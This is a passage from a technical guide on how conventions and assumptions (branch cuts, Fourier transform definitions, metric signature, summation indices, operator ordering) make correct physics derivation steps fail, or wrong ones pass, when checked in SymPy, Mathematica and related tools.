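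The correct root for k depends on how the text writes a wave. With e^(i(kx − ωt)), the root iκ gives a factor e^(−κx), so the wave decays as it enters the plasma, as it should. Many engineers write e^(i(ωt − kx)) instead. The same root then gives e^(κx), which grows without limit, so a correct statement that the wave decays fails the check.

The logarithm of a complex number has infinitely many values. *Refine* simplifies log(x^y) to y log x under the conditions that x is positive and y is real. The rule fails for x = −1 and y = 2, where the principal logarithm gives log 1 = 0 but 2 log(−1) = 2πi. Physicists run into the same problem with phases. The step log(e^(iφ)) = iφ is true for φ between −π and π, but at φ = 3π/2 the principal logarithm is −iπ/2. A phase that builds up over many cycles leaves that range within the first cycle.

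An automatic translator gets little help with these assumptions and conventions. The NIST formula library attaches an information box to each formula, but Greiner-Petter and colleagues report that the boxes hold no data on branch cuts, the lines where a function jumps from one branch to another. The translator LaCASt can use a condition attached to the formula, but not one that appears only in the surrounding text or in a title, which is where most of the conditions in a physics paper are.

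### Results that hold only under a condition

The integral of x^a from 0 to 1 is 1/(a + 1), provided the real part of a is greater than −1. Otherwise it diverges. Mathematica can return such an answer as a `ConditionalExpression`, which contains both the formula and its condition. Setting `GenerateConditions -> False` omits the condition, as does copying only the formula into the next line.

Leaving out a convergence condition can let a wrong result pass a check. The electric field energy per unit volume around a point charge falls off as 1/r⁴, and a thin spherical shell has a volume proportional to r². The energy within a distance R is therefore proportional to ∫ r⁻² dr from 0 to R, which is infinite. The general formula for ∫ rᵃ dr from 0 to R, R^(a+1)/(a + 1), holds only for a > −1. Without that condition, it gives −1/R at a = −2, and a derivation claiming this negative total would pass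 even though the energy density is positive everywhere.

Some physicists want exactly that value, though. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, a set of theoretical physics problems with worked solutions, include one on gravitons that uses

∫ ω^(Δ−2) dω = Λ^(Δ−1)/(Δ − 1), with ω from 0 to Λ,

near Δ = 0. The integral diverges there, and at Δ = 0 the formula gives −1/Λ, the same expression as for the point charge. The solution says explicitly that it continues the formula from the values of Δ where the integral converges. Under that rule the step is correct, and a check that insists on ordinary convergence would reject it. So the translator has to find out which rule the author is using.

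A computer algebra system can also return a harmless-looking zero for a divergent integral. Odari Kibisi Charles (2026) discussed an example on SymPy's mailing list in *SymPy Fourier Transform of Cosine and Sine Returns Zero*. The correct transforms consist of delta functions, covered in a section below. If the system returns zero for both, the false claim that a sine and a cosine have the same transform reduces to 0 = 0 and appears true.

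### Competing definitions of the Fourier transform

Mathematicians, physicists and engineers define the Fourier transform differently. MathWorld lists three versions: one with 2π in the exponent, one in terms of angular frequency with a factor of 1/(2π) on the inverse, and one with a factor of 1/√(2π) on both the transform and its inverse. The sign of the exponent also varies.

SymPy's `fourier_transform` puts 2π in the exponent. Mathematica's `FourierTransform` by default uses 1/√(2π) and a positive exponent. Even a package built on SymPy can differ from it: the symbolic package for Octave, a free program for numerical work, calls SymPy, but according to Octave's *Method on @sym* its `fourier` function uses angular frequency and no prefactor. Working out the integral of e^(−x²/2) by hand from each definition gives:

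| System | Definition | Transform of e^(−x²/2) | At k = 0 | At k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | ∫ f(x) e^(−2πikx) dx | √(2π) e^(−2π²k²) | 2.507 | 0.0000000067 |
| Mathematica | (1/√(2π)) ∫ f(x) e^(ikx) dx | e^(−k²/2) | 1 | 0.607 |
| Octave | ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx | √(2π) e^(−k²/2) | 2.507 | 1.520 |

A quantum mechanics text may say that the Fourier transform of e^(−x²/2) is e^(−k²/2). This is correct in the text's own convention but fails a check against SymPy's default convention, because the two results differ by about 1.5 at k = 0.

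The width of a Fourier transform distinguishes SymPy's definition from Octave's, since both give the same value at k = 0. *The Fourier transform*, an online textbook chapter, applies SymPy's function to e^(−η|t|) and finds that the result falls to half its peak height at a frequency of η/(2π). With either of the other two definitions, the half-height point is at η.

Testing the set-up on a Gaussian does not reveal the sign of the exponent in the Fourier transform, because the Gaussian is symmetric and its transform is the same for both signs. Testing it on a derivative does, because the transform of f′ is ik times the transform of f with Octave's definition and −ik times with Mathematica's.

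Language models also drop factors of 2π when they write derivations. *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions* (Meadows, James and Freitas, 2024) includes a derivation by OpenAI's GPT-4 that gets a delta-function integral wrong by a factor of 2π. The derivation still scored 81 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text.

Mathematica's option `FourierParameters -> {0, -2 Pi}` reproduces SymPy's definition of the Fourier transform. For a check, entering the integral from the text, with its prefactor and exponent, is usually safer than using the built-in function, because a reader can then compare the input with the text.

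### The sign of the metric

In relativity the energy E and momentum of a particle form a single four-component vector p, and its square p² gives opposite signs to the energy part and the momentum part. Particle physicists often use the signature (+, −, −, −), where the first sign belongs to energy. In units where the speed of light is 1,

p² = E² − |**p**|² = m².

With the signature (−, +, +, +), which is common in work on gravity, the same particle has

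p² = −E² + |**p**|² = −m².

For E = 5 and |**p**| = 3, the mass is 4, and p² is 16 with signature (+, −, −, −) and −16 with (−, +, +, +). If a paper uses the first signature but the script uses the second, the correct step p² = m² fails the check because p² − m² evaluates to −32 instead of 0, while the incorrect step p² = −m² passes.

The equation (p²)² = m⁴ holds with both signatures, so it is useless as a test of the set-up. Other formulas go wrong without an obvious sign error. For example, many calculations contain the factor 1/(p² − m²), which becomes infinite for a free particle in the first convention. If someone copies it into a script that uses the other signature, the denominator is −2m² and the factor is finite. The signature also determines the signs that appear when a physicist raises or lowers an index, which the next section covers.

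### A pendulum released at 60 degrees

A pendulum of length L that starts from rest at an angle θ₀ has the period

T = 4√(L/g) K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind:

K(k) = ∫ dφ/√(1 − k² sin²φ), with φ from 0 to π/2.

SymPy's `elliptic_k` and Mathematica's `EllipticK` compute this integral with m in place of k², so the correct input is m = k². At θ₀ = 60°, k is 0.5 and the correct input is 0.25, but a translator who sees K(k) and types `elliptic_k(k)` enters 0.5. The last column below uses L = 1 m and g = 9.81 m/s², and the small-angle period is 2π√(L/g).

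| Input | K | Period relative to small-angle value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (correct) | 1.6858 | 1.073 | 2.15 s |
| 0.5 (mistaken) | 1.8541 | 1.180 | 2.37 s |

Both results are plausible, since a wide swing should take somewhat longer than a small one. The second is the correct period for a pendulum released at 90°, where m = sin²(θ₀/2) = 0.5.

Checking the limit as θ₀ goes to zero doesn't reveal the mistake, because K is π/2 at zero under either definition, so both encodings approach the small-angle period. They differ in the next term of the expansion. Relative to the small-angle period, the correct period grows as 1 + θ₀²/16, which gives 1.069 at 60°, close to the exact value. The mistaken one grows as 1 + θ₀/8, which can't be right because the period must be the same whether the pendulum starts on the left or the right, and a term proportional to θ₀ would change sign.

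### Conventions written into the problem

Recent sets of physics problems for language models state their conventions in the question. Woodward and colleagues generated more than 2,500 problems in quantum field theory. The model answers each one with a Python function, and a grader compares the function's output with a reference, typically at five inputs and to within 10⁻⁶. A correct answer that used a different metric signature from the reference would fail, so the question has to specify the signature.

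One problem is to find the number C in F = C·v, where F measures how strongly a current J creates a massless particle, the Goldstone boson, and v is a constant of the theory. Expanding J by hand gives v times the derivative of π, the field that creates the boson, plus terms that don't contribute. The problem's "Conventions" line sets the matrix element ⟨0|π(x)|π(p)⟩ to e^(−ip·x), which makes C equal to 1. Some textbooks include an extra factor of 1/√(2E) in this matrix element, where E is the boson's energy. C would then depend on the energy, and the problem would have no single number as its answer.

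Stated conventions can reveal too much, and in a few problems they revealed most of the method. When Woodward and colleagues corrected those problems, the validation score fell from about 60 to about 54. They would now write one list of conventions for the whole collection.

Another approach is to ask for a quantity that doesn't depend on the convention. One of the problems asks for the ratio between photon propagators in two gauges, each contracted with itself. Overall signs and normalisations cancel in this ratio, which works out by hand to d/(d − 1) in d dimensions, or 4/3 in four.

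Zhang and colleagues state some conventions and grade others flexibly. In their graviton problem, they specify that A^[μ B^ν] means A^μ B^ν − A^ν B^μ, without the factor of 1/2 that many authors include, but they accept any consistent choice of polarisations and overall phases. In another problem, the phrase "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" turned out to be ambiguous, since the derivative could be taken with respect to N or log N. For the logarithm of N³, these give 3/N and 3. They accepted either reading if the solver stated it and used it consistently. This is fair to the solver, but somebody has to read the answer, because a direct numerical comparison would reject one of the two.

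Leaving assumptions out of a question makes the answer worse, at least with older models. Meadows and colleagues gave language models the premises and the final equation of a physics derivation, and found that the models' derivations got worse when one or two of the premises were removed. The researchers concluded that the models mostly ignored the physical context and worked backwards from the final equation.

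A solver may not follow a convention even when it is stated. One question by Zhang and colleagues defines rotation generators M for which the bracket of M₁₂ and M₂₃ is M₁₃. DeepSeek v4 Pro kept the definitions and still got −M₁₃. A consistently reversed sign convention could have justified the minus sign, but the answer didn't use one. In a string theory problem, Qwen3.7-Max found the right oscillation frequencies but used them as energies, without the factor 1/(α′p⁺) that the stated choice of time coordinate requires. It got none of the five parts right, while the other four models got all five, so the wording was probably clear enough. A check in units where α′p⁺ = 1 would have missed the error.

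Even when a question fixes the convention for the answer, a solver can use a different one in the intermediate steps. For example, the solver can work with the metric signature (−, +, +, +) throughout and convert at the end. If a translator then encodes every line with the signature from the question, correct lines will fail when checked.

### What to write down before encoding a step

SymPy's *Best Practices* recommends creating symbols with `symbols()`, which accepts assumptions in the same line. That takes care of the first item below. The others need a comment or, better, an explicit formula in the script:

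- for each symbol, whether it is real, positive or an integer, which values are excluded, and what in the text or the physics justifies this
- inequalities between symbols, such as r > R
- for each integral or infinite sum, the condition for convergence, or the rule that gives it a value when it diverges
- the branch of any root, logarithm or inverse trigonometric function whose argument can be negative or complex
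- the full integral for each transform, with its prefactor and the sign of its exponent
- the metric components, the units, and the normalisation of states and antisymmetric brackets
- the value of a step function at zero, if the calculation uses it
- for each special function, its defining formula and one value at a point where rival definitions disagree

The formula for the pendulum's period assumes that L and g are positive, that θ₀ lies between 0 and π, and that K(k) is the integral with k² under the root. SymPy's `elliptic_k` takes k² as its argument, so the period is written `4*sqrt(L/g)*elliptic_k(sin(theta0/2)**2)`. As a test, K should be about 1.6858 when θ₀ is 60°.

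## Repeated indices and sums that are not written

The summation convention, under which a repeated index stands for a sum, comes from Albert Einstein's work on general relativity. With it, the product of two matrices becomes

C_ij = A_ik B_kj.

Here k is a dummy index, which the sum runs over. The letters i and j are free indices, and the equation holds for every pair of values of i and j. In three dimensions it stands for nine equations, each with a sum of three products on the right. All terms of an equation must have the same free indices, and no index may appear more than twice in a term. Renaming k to any unused letter changes nothing, but renaming it to j gives A_ij B_jj, where j appears three times and the sum has no clear meaning.

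In some equations, a repeated index doesn't indicate a sum. *Einstein Summation Convention*, a documentation page for the chemistry program NWChemEx, gives the elementwise product C_ij = A_ij B_ij as an example of what the traditional convention doesn't allow. Physicists write similar equations anyway. In M v_i = λ_i v_i, for example, i usually just numbers the eigenvectors of M, but a translator who applied the convention mechanically would sum the right side over i.

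Relativity also distinguishes upper from lower indices. The metric converts one into the other, p_μ = g_μν p^ν, and a sum pairs an upper index with a lower one. The particle from the previous section, with energy 5 and momentum 3, has p^μ = (5, 3, 0, 0) if it moves along the first axis. With the signature (+, −, −, −), the lowered version is (5, −3, 0, 0). Then p_μ p^μ is 16, as before, while summing the squares of the components of p^μ gives 34. In ordinary space with Cartesian coordinates, the two versions are equal, so many authors write all indices as subscripts.

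### One scalar for all the coordinates

The crudest encoding drops the index and uses a single symbol x for the position x_i. The table compares its results with the correct three-dimensional results, worked out by hand. ∂_j means the derivative with respect to x_j, and r is the distance from the origin. In this encoding, r becomes √(x²), which equals x for positive x.

| Expression | Correct value | With one scalar x |
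|---|---|---|
| ∂_j(x_i x_i) | 2x_j | 2x |
| ∂_i x_i | 3 | 1 |
| ∂_j(x_i x_j) | 4x_i | 2x |
| ∂_i(x_i/r³), away from r = 0 | 0 | −2/x³ |

The step ∂_j(x_i x_i) = 2x_j passes because only one term of the sum, x_j², depends on x_j, so one-dimensional calculus gives the right result. In ∂_i x_i, all three terms contribute 1, but the scalar encoding keeps only one of them, so the correct step ∂_i x_i = 3 fails and the false step ∂_i x_i = 1 passes. Testing the encoding on the first row would therefore not reveal the problem in the second. The last row is the divergence of a point charge's electric field, which vanishes away from the charge.

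This encoding also can't detect mismatched indices. The malformed equation F_i = m a_j becomes F = m a, which looks fine.

### Indexed symbols without a sum

A translator can keep the indices in SymPy by creating `M` and `x` with `IndexedBase` and writing a matrix-vector product as `M[i, j]*x[j]`. According to SymPy's *Indexed Objects*, repeated indices in a product imply a summation, but the documented output is still `M[i, j]*x[j]`. Only functions that check for repeated indices treat the product as a sum.

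SymPy's *Module with functions operating on IndexedBase, Indexed and Idx objects* describes `get_indices`, which finds the free indices in an expression. It finds none in `A[i, i]` and one, i, in `x[i] + A[i, j]*y[j]`. For `x[i] + y[j]` it raises an exception, because the two terms have different free indices. The error message prints the invalid sum, so SymPy had already built it, and a script that doesn't call `get_indices` gets no warning.

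SymPy treats `x[i]*y[i]` as a sum over i. However, it stores `x[i]*x[i]` as `x[i]**2`, which its index functions interpret as squaring each element, according to a comment in its source code. For x = (3, 4), a physicist who writes x_i x_i means 25, but the elementwise square is (9, 16). A derivation that starts from x_i y_i and then sets y = x therefore changes meaning at the substitution, even though its notation is correct throughout.

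Expanding brackets can cause a similar problem. In `(x[i] + A[i, j]*y[j])*x[j]`, the j inside the bracket is a dummy and the j outside is free. SymPy's index functions handle this correctly by doing the inner sum first. If the user then calls `expand()`, the second term becomes `A[i, j]*y[j]*x[j]`, which has three j's and no record of which two belonged to the inner sum. The documentation warns about this and recommends a unique letter for every sum that should stay separate.

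### The square of a_i b_i

Reusing a dummy index can also give a plausible wrong number. Let a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4). Then a_i b_i = 3 + 8 = 11, and its square is 121. To write the square without brackets, the translator needs a second dummy index:

a_i b_i a_j b_j = 9 + 24 + 24 + 64 = 121.

The repeated index in a_i b_i implies a sum over i, so squaring that sum requires a second index, as in a_i b_i a_j b_j. If the sum's two terms are 3 and 8, its square is 121. Reusing i gives a_i b_i a_i b_i, and a program that sums this over i gets 9 + 64 = 73 because the two cross terms, 24 each, are missing.

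This makes a well-known identity fail. In two dimensions,

(a_1 b_2 − a_2 b_1)² = (a_i a_i)(b_j b_j) − (a_i b_i)².

The left side is (4 − 6)² = 4, and the right side is 5 × 25 − 121 = 4. With 73 in place of 121, the right side becomes 52 and a correct step fails. A test with a vector along one axis wouldn't reveal the problem, because there are no cross terms. For a = (1, 0) and the same b, both versions give 9. Physicists often choose axes this way to simplify a calculation.

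The collision can happen even if the translator types the expression correctly. xAct, a set of tensor packages for Mathematica, uses Mathematica's ordinary multiplication and powers, including the built-in rule that (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ. xAct writes a lower index with a minus sign, and its *9.3. Scalar and scalar functions* shows the rule splitting `(v[a] v[-a])^2` into a product of two squares, which destroys the pairing of upper and lower indices. The user has to type `Scalar[v[a] v[-a]]^2` instead, where the wrapper `Scalar` hides the dummy index from the rest of the expression.

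Multiplying a stored expression by itself causes the same problem. In xAct's *9.2. Replace indices*, `expr` contains T[a, b] T[−a, −b], and the guide labels the product `expr expr` incorrect. `ReplaceDummies` gives the second copy new letters. The guide also advises against renaming indices with Mathematica's ordinary replacement rules, which don't check whether a letter is already in use.

Other systems rename dummy indices automatically. Cadabra, a computer algebra system for field theory, does this during substitution, using a set of letters that the user must first declare. In an example from Cadabra's *Indices, dummy indices and automatic index renaming*, replacing Q by F_ab F^ab in G_ab Q gives G_ab F_cd F^cd. Cheb-Terrab's *Automatic handling of collision of tensor indices in products* describes a similar change to Maple's Physics package, which now turns `T[a, a]^2` into a product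 with a second dummy index.

Indices can be renamed automatically only if it is clear which ones belong together. Maple leaves `A[a]*B[a]*C[a]` unchanged and reports that a appears three times only when the user calls `Check`. The user can add brackets to specify either (A·B)C or A(B·C). If A = (1, 2), B = (3, 4) and C = (5, 6), these are (55, 66) and (39, 78), so the program should not guess which one the user meant.

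Fresh dummy names can also make equal terms look different. A function in xAct's *5.1. Unique dummies and screening* creates a new dummy each time it is used, which prevents collisions. But `w[a] - w[a]` then contains two different internal names, and Mathematica doesn't automatically reduce it to zero, so a check that stopped there would wrongly treat the two terms as unequal. A reply in *Simplifing sum of equal contracted tensors with different dummy indexes* (2018), a thread on xAct's mailing list, recommends applying `ToCanonical` or `Simplification` to the whole expression, so that terms differing only in their dummy letters combine.

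### Writing out the sum

An explicit `Sum` in SymPy limits the dummy index to its own expression. With a and b as above, `Sum(a[i]*b[i], (i, 1, 2))**2` evaluates to 121, while `Sum(a[i]*b[i]*a[i]*b[i], (i, 1, 2))` evaluates to 73. SymPy accepts the second input because it is a valid sum of products, but a reader can at least see which sum the translator entered.

`Sum` doesn't distinguish upper from lower indices. Adding up `p[mu]*p[mu]` for the momentum above gives 34 instead of 16, unless the translator includes the metric. `Sum` also doesn't check that all terms of an equation have the same free indices. Two equal sums with different dummy letters have different expression trees, so `==` returns False for them. If the limits are numbers, the translator can avoid this by evaluating both sums with `doit()`. With a symbolic upper limit n, a sum may stay unevaluated and the comparison may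 be inconclusive.

### Expanding into components

A more thorough approach is to choose a dimension and replace every tensor with an array of its components. In three dimensions, the position becomes (x_1, x_2, x_3), and ∂_i x_i becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Every sum becomes ordinary addition, so the software has no indices to misinterpret.

If both sides are polynomials in the components, as in the identity for a and b, the system can expand their difference and cancel matching terms. The result is zero exactly when the encoded identity holds in that dimension, so the check always gives a definite answer. Derivatives of roots or trigonometric functions may still need `simplify`, which has the limits described earlier.

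Both main systems, Mathematica and SymPy, have functions for summing over repeated indices. Wolfram's *EinsteinSummation* takes arrays and their index labels and sums over the repeated labels. SymPy's *Tensor* documents `replace_with_arrays`, which puts components into an expression with upper and lower indices. In its example, A has components (1, 2), the metric has diagonal entries 1 and −1, and A^i A_i evaluates to 1 − 4 = −3. Adding the squares without the metric would give 5.

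The disadvantage is size. An object with r indices in n dimensions has nʳ components. The Riemann tensor, which describes the curvature of spacetime, has four indices and so 4⁴ = 256 components, though symmetries make many of them equal or zero. Relativists often compute the scalar

K = R^αβμν R_αβμν.

Lowering or raising all four indices with a general metric adds four more sums, so the full expansion has 4⁸ = 65,536 products. A diagonal metric removes most of them. Each Riemann component is itself a long formula in derivatives of the metric.

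A component check also proves the claim only in the chosen dimension. Let A be any 2 × 2 matrix whose diagonal entries add up to zero. Multiplying out shows that

A_ik A_kj = ½ A_kl A_lk δ_ij,

so a check in two dimensions would rightly pass. In three dimensions it is false. If A is diagonal with entries 1, −1 and 0, its square has diagonal entries 1, 1 and 0, but the right side has 1, 1 and 1.

Many calculations in quantum field theory keep the dimension d as a variable. The ratio of photon propagators mentioned earlier was d/(d − 1), which is 4/3 in four dimensions. The incorrect formula d/3 would also pass a check at d = 4, but a check at d = 3 would distinguish them, since the correct formula gives 3/2 and d/3 gives 1. Checking several dimensions gives much better evidence than checking one, but it doesn't prove the formula for every d.

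### What NRPyLaTeX asks the author to declare

NRPyLaTeX is a free program that takes tensor equations in LaTeX and expands them into SymPy components. Sible and Etienne (2021) designed it for general relativity, where people otherwise retype long formulas by hand and make mistakes. Users add declarations for the software as LaTeX comments, which don't appear in the typeset document, so they can stay in the same file as the equations.

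The tutorial for NRPyLaTeX version 1.2.3 declares a four-dimensional tensor h with the line `% define hUD --dim 4` and then enters `h = h^\mu{}_\mu`. The printed result is

`h = hUD00 + hUD11 + hUD22 + hUD33`

This is the sum that SymPy's `KroneckerDelta(i, i)` left out in the first section. The letters U and D stand for an upper and a lower index, and numbering starts at 0. The tutorial's other declarations settle more questions that LaTeX leaves open:

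| Declaration | What it settles |
|---|---|
| `% define gDD --dim 4 --metric` | which tensor raises and lowers indices |
| `% define FUU --dim 4 --sym anti01` | that F changes sign when its indices swap |
| `% define k --const` | that derivatives of k are zero |
| `% coord [t, r, \theta, \phi]` | which coordinates the components and derivatives refer to |

In curved space or curved coordinates, physicists also need the metric for derivatives, because the covariant derivative ∇ contains extra terms built from it. NRPyLaTeX stops with an error if the user writes ∇ without having declared a metric. Some papers use two metrics, and then a hat on the derivative selects the metric with a hat. By default, the program lets Latin indices run over three values and Greek indices over four. This is a common convention, but some relativity books use Latin letters for all four values, and a translator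 working from one of those has to override the default.

Leaving out a symmetry can make a correct step fail. If F_ab is antisymmetric, F_ab x^a x^b is zero. In two dimensions it expands to

F_00 x_0² + (F_01 + F_10) x_0 x_1 + F_11 x_1²,

where the subscripts on x just number its components. Without the declaration, SymPy treats the four components of F as unrelated symbols, and nothing cancels. Declaring an antisymmetry that F doesn't have would make the same claim pass when it should fail.

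NRPyLaTeX also checks the indices. It rejects v^μ = T^μ_ν u_ν because both ν's are lower indices, and v^μ = T^μ_ν u_μ because the free indices don't match. By the first rule it should also reject a_i b_i, which is valid notation in ordinary space. The translator then has to write a^i b_i, but the rejection is visible and does no harm.

These checks can't catch an equation that is wrong but has legal indices. In the tutorial, u_i = ε_ijk v^j w^k correctly expands into the three components of a cross product. Swapping v and w reverses the sign of every component without breaking any index rule.

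If a script contains both a scalar v and a vector v^i, NRPyLaTeX treats `v^2` as the third component of the vector, not as v squared. A kinetic energy of ½mv² would then become ½m times one component of the velocity. Sible and Etienne suggest typing `v^{{2}}` for the square, which looks the same on the page. In the tutorial's printed expression tree for (1 + x/n)ⁿ, x and n have the assumption `real=True`, although the user declared nothing. If the program treats a complex field φ in the same way, it will accept the false step |φ|² = φ².

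NRPyLaTeX treats an equation as a definition, which is perhaps the most important thing for a translator to know. The program stores the right-hand side under the name on the left, so entering a line from a derivation doesn't test whether the line is correct. If the name already has a value, the program overwrites the value and gives a warning. Users can switch this warning off, and several of the tutorial's own examples do. To check a step, the translator should store the two sides under different names and subtract them component by component.

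Sible and Etienne tested the program on the Schwarzschild metric, which describes the space around a spherical mass M. They entered the metric and the standard curvature formulas, and after simplification every component of the Einstein tensor was zero, as it should be in empty space. They also compared the scalar K with its known value. The paper gives that value as 48(GM/r)², apparently a misprint for 48(GM)²/r⁶, since K has units of 1/length⁴ and GM/r has no units when the speed of light is set to 1. The program could not have caught the error because the sentence containing it was typed by hand.

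### Tensor objects and proofs in any dimension

Some systems can work with tensors without a specified dimension. In SymPy's tensor module, the user declares a type of index, then the tensors and their symmetries. The module applies the summation convention and stores each summed pair of indices by position, without a name. According to a comment in SymPy's tensor code, indices have no range. The dimension matters only for the trace of the Kronecker delta, and it can be a symbol.

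The function `canon_bp` rewrites a product of tensors in a standard form, using the declared symmetries and renaming dummy indices. SymPy's documentation applies it to an antisymmetric tensor A and gets

A^a_b A^b_c A^c_a = 0.

For an antisymmetric matrix A, the sum A_ij A_jk A_ki is zero in every dimension. Swapping the indices on all three factors introduces three minus signs but gives the same sum read in the opposite order, so the sum equals its own negative. With only two factors, the signs cancel and the product can be nonzero. Mathematica can do a similar calculation with `TensorReduce`. Wolfram's *Symbolic Tensors* gives an example with a d × d matrix, where d is left as a symbol and the trace vanishes for odd powers but not for even ones.

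Index position may need a declaration here too. Cadabra rejects A_mn + B_m because the free indices don't match, but by default it accepts A_m + A^m and can combine the terms. This is harmless in ordinary space. In relativity, however, for a momentum with upper components (5, 3, 0, 0), the sum of the upper and lower versions is (10, 0, 0, 0), while doubling the upper one gives (10, 6, 0, 0). Declaring the indices with `position=fixed` makes Cadabra keep upper and lower indices distinct. xAct marks position with signs, and its `Validate` function checks an expression's syntax, but xAct's *5. Input Expressions* notes that few checks run during a computation, to save time.

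Some steps are harder with tensor objects than with components. SymPy's tensor module originally could not represent partial derivatives, according to a comment, apparently by one of its developers, on code published by the GitHub user Jason-S-Ross. The module therefore could not handle a step like ∂_i x_i = 3.

The standard form can also miss true identities. `canon_bp` uses only symmetries that relate one term to another, such as A_ab = −A_ba. The Riemann tensor also satisfies a cyclic identity with three terms:

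R_ijkl + R_iklj + R_iljk = 0.

SymPy's `canon_bp` doesn't use the cyclic identity of the Riemann tensor, so a correct step that depends on it can leave a nonzero remainder. A separate function, `riemann_cyclic`, applies the identity, and SymPy's documentation uses it to show that R^ijkl (R_ijkl − 2R_ikjl) is zero. Mathematica's `TensorReduce` has the same limitation in Wolfram's examples, so a nonzero remainder from either program doesn't show that the step is wrong.

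Expanding into components can settle such a case in a given dimension if the translator computes the Riemann tensor from a metric, as in the Schwarzschild example, because those components automatically satisfy the cyclic identity. If the translator instead enters R as an array of unrelated symbols and declares only the sign changes under swapped indices, the components don't include the identity either, and the correct step fails the check.

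## Operators whose order matters

The tensor components in the last section are ordinary numbers or functions, so a program can multiply them in any order. Quantum mechanics also uses operators, which turn one function into another. In the product AB, the operator B acts first and A acts on the result. If A multiplies a function by x and B differentiates it, then applying AB to x² gives x · 2x = 2x², while applying BA gives the derivative of x³, which is 3x².

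The commutator [A, B] = AB − BA is the difference between the two products, and the operators A and B commute if it is zero. Position x and momentum p don't commute, because [x, p] = iħ. But xp is written like any other product, and many authors leave off the hats that mark operators.

Matrices also depend on order. Take

A = ((0, 1), (0, 0)) and B = ((0, 0), (1, 0)),

where each inner bracket is a row. Both squares are zero, AB is diag(1, 0) and BA is diag(0, 1), where diag lists the entries on the diagonal. So (A + B)² = AB + BA = diag(1, 1), the identity matrix. The school formula A² + 2AB + B² gives diag(2, 0). A program that assumes AB = BA accepts the school formula anyway.

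### How SymPy and Mathematica multiply

SymPy assumes that symbols commute unless the translator specifies otherwise. Aaditya Nair, replying to Amit (2015) in the SymPy mailing list thread *Definite "getting started" document for assumptions*, explained that commutativity is the only property a new symbol has by default. SymPy then sorts the factors of each product. Aaron Meurer, replying to André (2022) in another thread on the list, *Respecting Tradition*, pointed out that `x*y == y*x` works only because of this sorting. If A and B are plain symbols, `A*B - B*A` therefore becomes 0 as soon as the translator enters it.

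Creating the symbols with `commutative=False` prevents this. SymPy separates the commuting factors of a product from the others, so in `B*x*A` an ordinary number x can move but B stays in front of A. `expand` then turns `(A + B)**2` into A² + AB + BA + B².

An expression entered as text can lose the non-commutative flag. *Non-commutative Sympify (or Simplify)* (2024), a reposted forum answer, passes the string `3*x*y - y*x - 2*x*y` to SymPy's `sympify` together with two non-commuting symbols and gets `x*y - y*x`. Without those symbols, `sympify` creates new ones that commute by default, and the expression reduces to 0.

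The commutativity flag also applies to individual symbols, not pairs. SymPy defines a commutative object as one that commutes with every other object. For two particles, x₁ commutes with p₂ but not with p₁. If all four symbols are declared non-commuting, SymPy does not reduce x₁p₂ − p₂x₁ to zero, so the translator has to supply the relation x₁p₂ = p₂x₁ separately.

SymPy's quantum module has an `Operator` class whose members keep their order without a flag. The translator usually has to type these expressions by hand, since SymPy's LaTeX parser misread even a simple bra when the Physics Derivation Graph project tried it. The module's `Commutator` object stays unevaluated until the user calls `doit()`, and SymPy's *Commutator* notes that it returns [B, A] as −[A, B]. The paper *SymPy* prints an expansion that respects order:

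[C + B, AD] = −[A, B]D − [A, C]D + A[B, D] + A[C, D].

D stays on the right in the first two terms, and A stays on the left in the others. However, an operator named `p` has no built-in connection with momentum. Checking [x, p] = iħ with two generic operators leaves xp − px − iħ, because the user has not supplied the commutation relation.

Mathematica's ordinary product, `Times`, also sorts its factors. Mathematica has a second product for operators, written `a**b`. According to Wolfram's *NonCommutativeMultiply*, this product only removes redundant brackets. It doesn't reduce `1**a` to `a`, and `Expand` and `Simplify` do not act on it. A script that relies on `Simplify` would therefore leave the correct step `(a + b)**c == a**c + b**c` undecided. In Python, `a**b` means a to the power b, so a formula copied from Mathematica into SymPy changes meaning without an error.

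Wolfram's newer function *NonCommutativeExpand* does expand these products, and it can test whether two ordered polynomials are equal by expanding their difference. It treats every variable, including ħ, as an operator unless the user declares it a scalar. It also doesn't reduce a matrix times its inverse, such as U⁻¹U, to 1 unless the user declares that relation.

By default, no two variables commute. The user can also declare a list of commutation relations, but then every pair missing from the list commutes, according to Wolfram's *Non‐Commutative Algebras*. A user who enters the relation for x₁ and p₁ but forgets the one for x₂ and p₂ has told the program that x₂p₂ = p₂x₂.

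Other systems have different defaults. In NCAlgebra, an add-on for Mathematica, lower-case letters don't commute. REDUCE's *Non-Commuting Operators* describes a declaration that applies to operators such as u but not to the variables x and y. Once u is declared, u(x)u(y) − u(y)u(x) isn't simplified to zero. According to Cadabra's *Symbol ordering and commutation properties*, alphabetical sorting is almost never what a physicist wants, and Cadabra lets the user choose the order.

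### A product of exponentials

For ordinary numbers, e^A e^B = e^(A+B). For operators the exponent needs another term:

e^A e^B = e^(A + B + [A,B]/2).

This holds when [A, B] commutes with both A and B. Multiples of x and p satisfy the condition, since their commutator is just a number. Expanding both sides shows where the extra term comes from. The second-order terms on the left are A²/2 + AB + B²/2. On the right they are

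(AB − BA)/2 + (A² + AB + BA + B²)/2 = A²/2 + AB + B²/2,

so the two sides agree. Without the commutator, the right side would contain (AB + BA)/2 in place of AB. With its sign reversed, it would contain BA.

If A and B are commuting symbols, [A, B] is zero on input and all three versions become e^A e^B = e^(A+B). The correct formula and both wrong ones therefore pass, as would a version with any other coefficient in front of the commutator.

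A test with two 3 × 3 matrices can distinguish the versions. Let A have a 1 in row 1, column 2, and B a 1 in row 2, column 3, with zeros everywhere else. Then AB has a single 1, in the top right corner, and BA = 0. Multiplying their commutator by A or B on either side gives zero, so the condition holds. The top right entry of e^A e^B is 1, and the table shows the value each version gives for that entry.

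| Exponent on the right | Left minus right, second order | With commuting symbols | Top right entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + [A,B]/2 | 0 | passes | 1 |
| A + B | [A,B]/2 | passes | 1/2 |
| A + B − [A,B]/2 | [A,B] | passes | 0 |

Declaring A and B non-commuting is still not enough for a full check of the formula, because the condition on [A, B] is a premise. At third order, the two sides differ by

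([A, [A, B]] − [B, [A, B]])/12,

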